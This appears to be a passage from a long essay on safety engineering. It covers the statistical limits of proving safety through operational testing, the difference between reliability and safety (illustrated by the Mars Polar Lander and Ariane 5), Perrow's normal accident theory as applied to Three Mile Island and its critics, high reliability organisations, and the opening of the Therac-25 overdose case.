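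Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 using Bayesian inference, which calculates how much new evidence should change existing beliefs. Jones quotes a message in which Strigini summarises the argument. For commercial aviation, where the target is one accident in a billion hours, they found that the flying done before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence an assessor already had.

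If an assessor begins by treating every possible accident rate as equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without an accident, the probability that it will run for another x hours without one is t/(t + x). After 1,000 accident-free hours, the assessor should therefore expect a 50% chance of another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. Anyone who is confident about a billion hours must have other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the other evidence offered at the time did not justify such confidence either.

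Nobody could have established the safety of airliners by test flights, and engineers were relying on something besides the record when they approved them. This does not mean that airliners are unsafe.

### Why the count restarts

All these calculations assume that p is the same in every trial. A repair changes p, usually for the better but sometimes for the worse. If a developer corrects a fault after 200 million miles, the corrected car is probably safer, but strictly speaking it has no driving record yet. Fly-fix-fly can therefore improve a system while invalidating the statistical evidence that it is safe.

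In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) objects to the RAND calculation because every software update, perhaps one a week, potentially invalidates the earlier experience, as does every change in road conditions. Strigini agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but he still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a company's claim fails even with all its miles included, it will certainly fail once some are excluded.

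Starting again from zero is too strict for a minor change, though, such as putting a new radio in a car. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) suggests a way to carry evidence over. Data from the old system often describe the new one poorly because the design, use and surroundings have all changed, and the new system rarely runs long enough to correct the error. The paper therefore recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to have raised or lowered the old reliability, though this estimate depends on the quality of their judgement.

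Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, describe when industry needs such arguments. For example, a manufacturer may want to put an ordinary commercial component into a safety system, or to use a product for a more demanding job than its original certificate covers. The product has a service history, but in a different environment.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much an old record is worth when a self-driving car moves to a new setting. Its example starts with 80 per cent confidence in the car and assumes that the new setting is probably no harder than the old one, because difficult situations are less common there. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to only about 89.9 per cent. Further old evidence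 adds very little because it can't settle whether the new setting is similar, so new scenarios soon matter much more.

Companies can also limit the harm while they gather new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer releases cars in stages and bases each stage on what the record so far supports. The developer still learns by operating the cars, but exposes few people to the risk early on, when it knows least.

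### Getting more from each test

A defender of learning from experience can reply that nobody sensible relies on mileage alone. Kalra and Paddock agree, and recommend adding accelerated tests, simulations, staged scenarios and pilot studies.

Staged tests can save a lot of time. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked car once in every million miles. Staging this 1,000 times with a dummy on a closed track would give testers as many examples as a billion miles on the road. If the car never hit the dummy, the rule of three would put the chance of a collision below 3 in 1,000 encounters, or 3 in a billion miles. The result covers only that danger, and it depends on the tests being realistic and on the estimate of how often children run out being accurate.

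Testers can save time by skipping the periods when a system sits idle between inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system against their strict target would take 16 days if the system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so it has no idle periods to skip. Testers must also determine whether each answer was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

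Precursors, the smaller events that come before serious accidents, provide more data because they happen more often. On American roads there were about 170 reported crashes for every death. If that ratio also held for self-driving cars, engineers could estimate the death rate from the crash rate and would need far fewer miles of driving. But a computer may avoid the minor crashes that people have and still make rare, fatal mistakes that people don't. A comparison of Google's cars with human drivers, which Kalra and Paddock cite, found that the cars might have fewer crashes with only property damage, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths. Glass cockpits are also a warning, because they changed the kinds of accidents as well as their number. Precursors are most reliable when the design is stable, which is also when the older methods work best.

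Engineers can also count evidence from before road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) responds to the RAND report by combining road miles with cautious assumptions about the evidence from design and earlier checks, which is more realistic than treating a new car as a complete unknown. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) finds that the earlier evidence must be very strong to make much difference. It proposes a separate safety subsystem that can prevent accidents when the main system goes wrong. The subsystem does not use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods, but it is only part of a solution for the strictest targets.

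Nuclear engineers similarly rely on several barriers. If an accident requires three barriers to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 demands, the combined probability is one in a billion, provided that the failures are independent. Testers can support each of the three figures with about 3,000 successful demands, but nobody could test the whole plant three billion times. The failures may not be independent, however, since a flood or a shared design error could disable all three barriers at once. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates for separately written versions of the same software. Nuclear engineers assumed independence because their barriers worked on different physical principles. Replacing physical devices with software undermines that assumption, and Leveson writes that this slowed the introduction of computers into nuclear plants.

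## Accidents in which no part failed: reliability is not safety

An accident can happen even when every part works. A driver can hit the car ahead with brakes in perfect order, and some spacecraft have been lost while their equipment did what its specifications required. Many accidents do start with a failure, but nuclear engineers who multiply the failure rates of three barriers assume that an accident requires one. Safety engineers explain accidents without failures by distinguishing reliability from safety, which people often treat as the same property.

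### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Reliability is the probability that a component or system meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Engineers judge reliability by comparing a system's behaviour with its specification, but to judge safety they have to consider the system's effects on people, property and the mission.

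Reliability and safety do not imply each other, according to Leveson and colleagues. A chemical plant that dependably makes its chemicals while poisoning the people who live around it is reliable, because its mission is to make chemicals, but it is not safe. A plant that is never built is safe but not reliable, because it harms no one and produces nothing. They add that reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated average time between failures of 10,000 years.

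A system can also be safe because it often stops working. A factory press might be built to halt whenever its sensors give a doubtful reading of where the operator's hands are. If the sensors are poor, the press halts many times a day, which makes it unreliable, but it cannot crush anyone while stopped. If the owner made it ignore doubtful readings, it would run more reliably and probably injure more people.

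This works only if the system has a harmless state to stop in. An airliner in flight has none, so its safety depends heavily on reliable engines. Leveson uses a valve to show that engineers cannot judge safety from a component alone. They can measure how often the valve opens on command, but they cannot call it safe until they know what it connects to and when it will open. A benchmark score, which measures an AI model on a standard set of tasks, likewise describes a component.

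Her most surprising example is a pressure tank that becomes more dangerous in one respect as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a tank works at 10 times atmospheric pressure and bursts at 20. If engineers strengthen it to burst at 40, it will rupture less often. But if a heater sticks on and the pressure keeps climbing, the stronger tank won't burst until the gas inside can release at least twice as much energy.

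The stronger tank may still be the better choice. If it ruptures a tenth as often and does twice the damage each time, the expected damage falls by four-fifths. Leveson claims only that the losses may be worse when a rupture occurs. An engineer who looks only at the failure rate will miss that, and may also miss a relief valve that would release the gas long before either tank burst.

### Wear and design flaws

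Reliability engineers have good methods for parts that wear out or break at random. They can run a thousand bearings to failure, calculate the failure rate, and tell operators when to replace theirs. They can also make a part stronger than it needs to be, or install a spare, which helps because two bearings rarely break at the same moment.

A design flaw is present in every copy of a part from the first day, so replacing the part with a new one made from the same drawing does not remove the flaw. A spare may therefore fail under the same conditions.

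The European Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight, in June 1996, although no part had failed. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function that Ariane 5 did not need. About half a minute after lift-off, that function received a value it could not handle. The engineers had programmed the computer to shut down in such a case, assuming that its hardware had broken and the backup would take over. The backup was running the same software on the same value, so it shut down too. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

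In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson examined Ariane 5 and four other missions. She argues that software is pure design and cannot wear out, so every software error is a design error. She found that in most of the accidents, the software and hardware met their specifications but behaved disastrously together.

Her description fits some of the five better than others. On the Milstar launch someone mistyped a constant, and on Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999, a ground software file gave thruster data in English units instead of metric. Those were mistakes in carrying out a design, but no hardware had to break for either mission to go wrong, and a spare computer with the same data would have made the same error.

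Statisticians who calculate failure rates for software have a good argument that these rates are meaningful. A flaw may be permanent while the input that triggers it arrives unpredictably, so the software can fail at a measurable rate as long as its use stays the same.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting as planned before it entered the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut down the descent engines too early.

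The board had no flight data because the lander carried no transmitter for the descent. Managers had decided to spend money only on what directly helped it to land. The board considered 33 ways the lander could have been lost and rated seven as plausible, but had little doubt about the engine shutdown. Harwood of CBS News quotes an official as saying that "had everything else worked perfectly, this one would have gotten us".

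The lander was supposed to descend first on a parachute and then on its engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or they might tip the lander over. Each of the three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor that signaled when the leg touched the ground. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive signals from any leg as a touchdown.

When the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, the movement made the sensors send a brief false signal, which lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds in most ground tests. A signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those limits it depended on timing, so a 16-millisecond signal would cover two readings about six times in ten. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, planned for 2001, in a chamber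 at Martian temperatures. Both times at least one leg produced a signal long enough to count as a touchdown.

When the software received two consecutive signals, it stored a touchdown for that leg in its memory. The engine cut-off remained disabled until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres, about a minute later. The software then checked whether any sensor was signalling a touchdown, since a sensor that did so in mid-air had to be faulty. The sensors had returned to normal, so they all passed, but nothing had cleared the stored touchdown. With the cut-off now enabled, the software shut down the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

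A broken sensor would have been less dangerous than a working one that sent a brief signal at the wrong time, because the engineers had protected the lander against sensor failure. Before launch, they tested the software with one sensor stuck in the touchdown position, and it correctly ignored that sensor and waited for the other legs. JPL notes that the test gave the engineers some confidence in the software.

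Leveson and her colleagues use the Mars Polar Lander as their example of an accident in which every component worked. The legs unfolded correctly, the false touchdown signals were normal for the sensors, and the engines stopped on command. It is harder to say whether the software failed. The requirements for the whole lander said that the software must not use touchdown data until 12 metres above the surface, which engineers later changed to 40. When they wrote the separate software specification, they included the other touchdown requirements but left out that one. The software therefore met its own specification but not the lander's.

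A fix for a problem seen on earlier missions also contributed. Sudden changes in a computer's workload had caused problems on other spacecraft, so the lander's requirements called for the software to start reading the sensors well before landing, to keep the load constant. If the software had started at 40 metres, it would never have received the false signals.

The engineers had several chances to notice the flaw. A test on 16 June 1997 recorded the false signals, but when reviewers went through the software two weeks later, the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In June 1998 a test of the legs with the flight software running should have exposed the flaw, but an error in a drawing had led technicians to wire the sensors wrongly, so no signals got through. The technicians corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing on the footpads, but nobody unfolded the legs again.

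### What an investigator finds

If investigators had been able to recover the wreck, they would have found crash damage but otherwise good sensors, good engines and a computer that had correctly run its software. An investigator looking for a broken part would have had to report that there was none, or choose a suspicious part and replace it. A longer-lasting sensor would still have sent a signal when the legs unfolded, and a second computer would have stored the same false touchdown.

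Rocketdyne made a similar mistake with the Atlas D missile when it attributed the effects of a launch pad flaw to random engine failures. The habit of looking for broken parts may also help explain why the Air Force blamed so many crashes on pilots, since the pilot is the obvious suspect when nothing on the aircraft has broken.

The flaw in the lander was discovered by luck. An engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed the button that simulates touchdown before it was time, realised the mistake and let go. To the engineer's surprise, the engines still shut down too soon. This led to an analysis of the software, and the 2001 project corrected the flaw with a single line of code that cleared the stored touchdown signal.

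A defender of fly-fix-fly could fairly count this as a success, because the fix was cheap and nobody had died. But that success depended on a second lander with nearly the same software and on someone pressing a button at the wrong moment. Neither would have helped much if the investigators had stopped once they knew the sensors worked.

### A wider definition of failure

Leveson holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, a page on a reliability company's website, notes that this contradicts a common belief.

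A reliability engineer can reply that Leveson's point depends on too narrow a definition of failure. If a system also fails when its requirements are wrong or incomplete, then the lander's software failed, and so did the plant that poisoned its neighbours. Many engineers already use the word this way. JPL lists the premature engine shutdown as a "failure mode", although no component had to break for it to happen. Spaceflight Now quotes Thomas Young, who led another inquiry into the loss, as saying that the underlying cause was "inadequate software design and systems tests".

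The reply works quite well for the lander. The rule missing from the software requirements was in the requirements for the whole spacecraft, so an engineer who compared the two documents line by line could have found the omission. A test of that rule could also have caught the flaw. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) recommends that engineers write the known quirks of the hardware into the software requirements and repeat a test after correcting faults in it. Reliability engineers could accept all of that without adopting a new theory of accidents.

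But a wider definition makes failure much harder to measure. Engineers can estimate reliability because the specification defines which trials count as failures. If the specification itself may be wrong, they need some other standard. The lander's software could have passed a million tests against its own specification. To find the flaw, somebody had to start from an outcome to avoid, such as the engines stopping 40 metres up, and ask what could cause it, which is hazard analysis even if the engineers call it something else. A wider definition also doesn't make poisoning a chemical plant's neighbours a failure unless someone has already decided that it is an unacceptable loss.

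So the dispute over the word matters less than what engineers do after they settle it. Engineers who use the wide definition are doing what Leveson recommends if they search for hazards, but they will miss the same accidents as before if they keep measuring the failure rates of parts instead.

Leveson also objects to assigning probabilities to design errors. She argues that if the lander's engineers had known enough to include this sequence of events in a risk calculation, they would have known enough to change the software. Her argument is convincing when the correction is one line of code, but less so when a known flaw would be very expensive to remove, because a probability would help managers decide how urgent the correction is. It also gives them no way to judge how far to trust software whose flaws nobody has found yet.

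She is too pessimistic about fault trees, one of the reliability engineers' tools. She argues that they and similar techniques are not very effective against design errors because engineers developed them for random wear. But after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree for the Polar Lander's descent, and it included a premature touchdown signal. After the landing, another fault tree led engineers to a second design error, which could have stopped the lander from switching to its backup radio receiver.

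The first fault tree, made before the lander reached Mars, included the right danger. The specialists then asked the contractor, Lockheed Martin, how it had designed and tested the software. Its description left them with no concerns, but the software did not work as described.

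## Normal accident theory and its critics

The Polar Lander's engineers overlooked one interaction between its legs and its software, and they could have found it by comparing two documents. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in the 1980s that some systems contain so many possible interactions that nobody will find them all. He concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, however carefully people run them. If he is right, fly-fix-fly cannot make these systems safe, and neither can the hazard analysis that safety engineers want to add to it.

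According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help investigate the one at Three Mile Island.

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a nuclear reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. Water under high pressure carried heat from its core to steam generators, where the heat boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened when the pressure rose too high.

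At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, operators were cleaning part of the water system when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. Trouble with these pumps and their pipework had already shut the reactor down twelve times, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after maintenance, so the water did not reach the steam generators. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut while the reactor's cooling water escaped through it.

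Rosztoczy (2019), in *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident*, explains why the instruments then misled the operators. As the pressure fell, water in the core turned to steam, which kept the pressurizer's water level high while the reactor was losing water. No gauge measured the water in the core, and the operators had been trained to rely on the pressurizer level and not to let the pressurizer fill completely. They therefore cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. Nobody closed the backup valve for two hours and twenty minutes, and more than half the core melted.

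Rosztoczy, who had managed safety analysis for another reactor manufacturer and later worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), thinks the operators could still have worked out what was happening, for instance because the pipe leading from the relief valve was hot. But Perrow points out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the operators could learn little from a hot pipe.

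In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry written around 2000, Perrow attributes the accident to four failures that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. He presumably means the original pump trouble, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. It also found the operators' training greatly deficient and their written procedures confusing. Perrow goes further in the operators' defence, arguing that cutting back the cooling became an "error" only once people understood the accident, because the operators had to decide whether to do it before they could know what kind of accident they were in.

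### Complexity and coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984, enlarged 1999), Perrow attributes accidents of this kind to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling.

Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in unplanned or unfamiliar ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. It can arise because parts are close together, share a supply or control one another, or because operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. Perrow calls planned and visible interactions linear and stresses that they predominate in every system, including a nuclear plant.

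His example of a complex interaction is an accident on the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. The wreck cut the hull just where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door and heard a series of explosions. These were three nearly empty gas cylinders bursting in the heat, but the fire crew believed the oil was still producing explosive gas and gave up on that part of the ship. Nobody had designed any connection between the cargo, the engines and the cylinders, and they affected one another only because they were close together.

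A tightly coupled process has so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. The steps must happen in a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and any spare equipment must be built in because nobody can improvise it. According to Perrow, the steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two other designs.

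Complexity keeps operators from understanding a disturbance, and tight coupling leaves them no time to work it out. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, or system accident. By "normal" he means that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. He compares them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once.

He sorted industries and organisations on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

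| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

Perrow argues that only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to normal accidents. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it breaks, people understand what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex, with many unexpected interactions, but it is loosely coupled, so it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. If a complex, tightly coupled system could also kill hundreds of people at once, Perrow wants society to abandon it, shrink it or redesign it.

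### Why the last accident may say little about the next

Perrow's argument is a serious challenge to fly-fix-fly because small faults can combine in so many ways. Operators testified that Unit 2 had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two would at times be in the wrong position for no good reason. Suppose a plant has 1,000 parts that can each go wrong in one way. There are 1,000 possible single faults, 499,500 pairs, and about 41 billion sets of four. If engineers study an accident caused by four faults and prevent only that combination, they have dealt with one set in 41 billion. If they replace one of the four parts with something that never fails, they eliminate every set that includes it, but those make up only 0.4 per cent of the sets of four.

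Most combinations are harmless, and nobody knows how many are dangerous. If a few parts are involved in most of the dangerous ones, fixing those parts will help far more than we would expect from the number of combinations alone.

Diagnosis and repair also become harder. Perrow observes that investigators who find conditions A and B at a wrecked plant will blame them, but nobody looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident. Checking those plants might show that the accident also needed a condition C. On the tanker, a rule against keeping empty cylinders in that spot would have prevented the last misunderstanding, but it would hardly have made ships safer, since nobody knows where the next fire will be. After Three Mile Island, Babcock & Wilcox told plants to keep the emergency cooling running in such an accident. Perrow reports that these instructions proved dangerous at another plant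 a few months later and were soon revised to be closer to the old ones.

But Three Mile Island is a poor example of an unprecedented combination, because much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost the water supply to a steam generator. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes how the relief valve opened and then stayed open. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. The core was not damaged, because they found the stuck valve in time and the reactor was running at only about nine per cent of capacity.

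An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. According to Perrow, his memo reached the customer service division and stalled there. A colleague who asked about it at the water cooler got an offhand reply that there was no problem, but didn't know which problem the reply referred to. The company sent no new instructions until after Three Mile Island.

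Perrow answers that warnings stand out only afterwards. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the agency had no reasonable system for analysing them. This is a fair defence of the people who mislaid one memo, but it is less convincing about the valve, which by Rosztoczy's count had stuck open seven times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island.

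Rosztoczy argues that ordinary safety analysis would have prevented the accident or limited the damage. Babcock & Wilcox had calculated the effects of leaks ranging from the largest pipe break to an opening of about 0.1 square feet. The effects became milder as the leaks got smaller, and the calculations were expensive, so its engineers assumed that the trend would continue. The relief valve's opening was only about 2 square inches, or 0.014 square feet. Calculations after the accident showed that the trend reverses for very small leaks, which are more dangerous. Rosztoczy has the benefit of forty years' hindsight, but NRC rules already required analysis of the full range of leaks.

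So the accident on which Perrow based his theory could probably have been prevented either by learning from a near miss or by hazard analysis. This doesn't refute the theory, but it leaves fewer accidents that clearly fit it. Perrow himself excludes several of the best-known accidents, including the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal that killed thousands of people. He considers these avoidable and blames large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined.

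### When backups make things worse

Engineers usually protect a system against failing parts by adding spares and safety devices. Perrow argues that each addition also creates new ways for parts to interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) dispute much of Perrow's theory in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, but they find this part compelling.

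Spares, like a nuclear plant's barriers, help much less if one cause can disable them all. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose 5 per cent of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a bad batch of oil. Both will then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, fifty times as often. A third identical pump would barely improve on this, because the same causes would disable it too.

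People who check one another's work can make the same mistake. Three American manufacturers designed reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, and Rosztoczy writes that all three failed to analyse a stuck relief valve. Each had used earlier licence applications to judge what the NRC expected, and the NRC's reviewers tended to examine the areas they had examined before.

A backup can also encourage people to take greater risks, as NASA did when it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, trusting a second seal to hold if the first failed.

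In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examines accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons force and asks whether Perrow or his more optimistic rivals explain them better. By Perrow's account, Sagan sided with him and added a reason for pessimism, that the organisations involved had interests of their own. Their training was often ineffective, and they frequently failed to learn from accidents or drew harmful lessons from them. In a 1996 paper Sagan argued that redundancy can do more harm than good.

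Leveson and colleagues admire Sagan's collection of near misses but think it could be read as evidence either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked well. The warhead survived the Titan II explosion at Damascus, for example, but we cannot tell from that how close it came to detonating.

### High reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others instead studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and electricity grids. They called these high reliability organisations and tried to identify their common features.

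On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. At least three people shared control over how the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft, was set, and a senior officer oversaw them. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini found that people in these organisations, despite their technical knowledge, feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything.

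In 1999, Weick and two co-authors summarised the findings as five habits, which Dietterich describes in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). Staff are preoccupied with failure, so they study near misses, encourage one another to report mistakes, and treat a long period without problems as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They distrust simple explanations and bring in people with different training to challenge them. A small group always keeps track of the whole operation. Teams practise improvising. Authority goes to whoever has the relevant expertise, whatever their rank.

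Perrow doubts that an organisation can combine the central and local control that a complex, tightly coupled system needs. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for debate. Complexity also requires local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of a strange combination of small faults.

The optimists also want people to learn from operation, but mainly from events in which nobody dies. Aviation offers good evidence that this can work, some of it in Perrow's own book. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and instructions from air traffic control. The investigation found that United Airlines had already warned its pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting scheme. TWA had no such scheme. The government then set up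 a national scheme under NASA, with immunity in most cases for people who reported, and it was soon receiving more than 4,000 reports a year. Jerome Lederer had proposed a very similar arrangement in 1951.

### Objections to both sides

Leveson and her colleagues think both Perrow and the optimists reached their conclusions by classifying systems carelessly. Perrow put whole industries on his chart without measuring the complexity or coupling of any particular design. In a footnote, he admitted that he might have inferred these properties partly from how often each industry had accidents, and wrote that there was "no way to avoid this possible circularity". If he did, the chart cannot explain why some industries have more accidents than others.

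Normal accident theory does not predict accidents very well. Perrow put nuclear weapons and airliners in his most dangerous quadrant, for complex and tightly coupled systems, but nobody has accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, and airliners have a very low accident rate. Mining, which Perrow did not consider prone to system accidents, has always been dangerous. Leveson and her colleagues also cite oil refineries and chemical plants as examples of dangerous manufacturing, but this is unfair to Perrow, who put chemical plants in the most dangerous quadrant.

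The record on nuclear weapons is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation rules out only an annual probability above about 5 per cent. That record also leaves out accidents without a nuclear detonation, such as those at Damascus and Ellsworth.

A stronger objection is that the chart omits the consequences of an accident. A bakery and an explosives factory both transform materials, and both might be complex, but only the explosives factory could destroy a town. Perrow also defines an accident as a failure that damages the system and disrupts its output. That definition excludes a gas leak that kills hundreds without damaging the plant, as well as any accident in which no part fails.

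The optimists, in turn, studied organisations that were less complex and less tightly coupled than they supposed. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit and control the handover of aircraft between them, and keep planes far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Leveson and her colleagues conclude that the system is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. Perrow agrees, and writes that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. The case supports his view that complexity and tight coupling make systems dangerous, but it also shows that engineers can reduce both.

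The organisations had other advantages besides their stable, well-understood technology. The researchers observed the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without losing much. Calling off a landing was always the safer choice. At a busy airport it may not be, because a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off. Researchers also cannot tell whether successful organisations' habits made them successful unless they look for the same habits in organisations that had disasters.

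Even the word "reliable" is doubtful here. Dulac and colleagues note that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not, but the authorities would shut down almost any organisation that did worse.

The best case for the optimists may be SUBSAFE, an American navy programme to stop submarines from flooding. When Leveson and her colleagues wrote in 2009, no submarine had been lost through a hull failure in the programme's 45 years. They are impressed, but note that the programme has one narrow aim that hardly ever conflicts with a submarine's mission, whereas at most companies safety conflicts with other goals more often.

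### What "inevitable" means

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is true in one sense but not very informative. If a system has the same nonzero probability p of an accident every year, the probability of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows. This is as true of dams as of reactors. Over 40 years, an annual risk of 1 in 100 gives a 33 per cent chance of an accident, while a risk of 1 in 100,000 gives a 0.04 per cent chance. A government deciding whether to build the system needs to know p, which cannot be read from the system's position on Perrow's chart.

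In 1981 Perrow forecast about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. He thought the rarity of the worst ones might give the country "another five or ten years of grace". Some two decades later he wrote that several other nuclear accidents seemed to have been system accidents, but were close calls that had not gone as far as Three Mile Island. By then he also thought engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable.

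He underrated ways to improve safety without adding equipment. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or shape two plugs so that nobody can swap them. They can also prepare for an outcome without predicting its causes, even when faults can combine in too many ways to list. Shipbuilders, for example, provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

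Perrow's two properties are still useful warnings. Engineers cannot fully analyse or test a design if they cannot foresee how its parts will interact, and operators cannot rescue a system if they have no time to act. Leveson and her colleagues accept this and say engineers already try to reduce both properties. Perrow cites Wolf and Berniker's (1999) study of petroleum plants as a quantitative test that supports his theory.

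However, reducing complexity and tight coupling often makes a system more expensive or less efficient. Canada's CANDU reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Other changes would involve a smaller tradeoff. Perrow sees no engineering need to store spent fuel in pools on top of a nuclear plant, where a loss of power could start a second accident.

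## Warnings ignored and fixes that did not work

The memo about Davis-Besse that stalled before Three Mile Island shows that fly-fix-fly can break down even after people have seen the problem. They may blame the wrong part, choose too weak a fix or take too long to carry out a good one. They may also get used to a warning, or assume that something is safe because it has never caused trouble.

### The Therac-25: the wrong diagnosis

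The state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target, and a filter evened out the X-rays it produced. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient directly. The previous model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of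 them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software.

The first overdose burned a woman in Marietta, Georgia. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later AECL's engineers told him that it could not. Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept doing so until the machine shut down. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, while a typical treatment dose is about 200.

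AECL's engineers could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. They suspected one of the switches that told the computer where the turntable was, so they changed how the computer read the switches and added a software check. The company then told hospitals that the changes had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet it admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely, because the accident resembled a later one, but nobody can now prove it.

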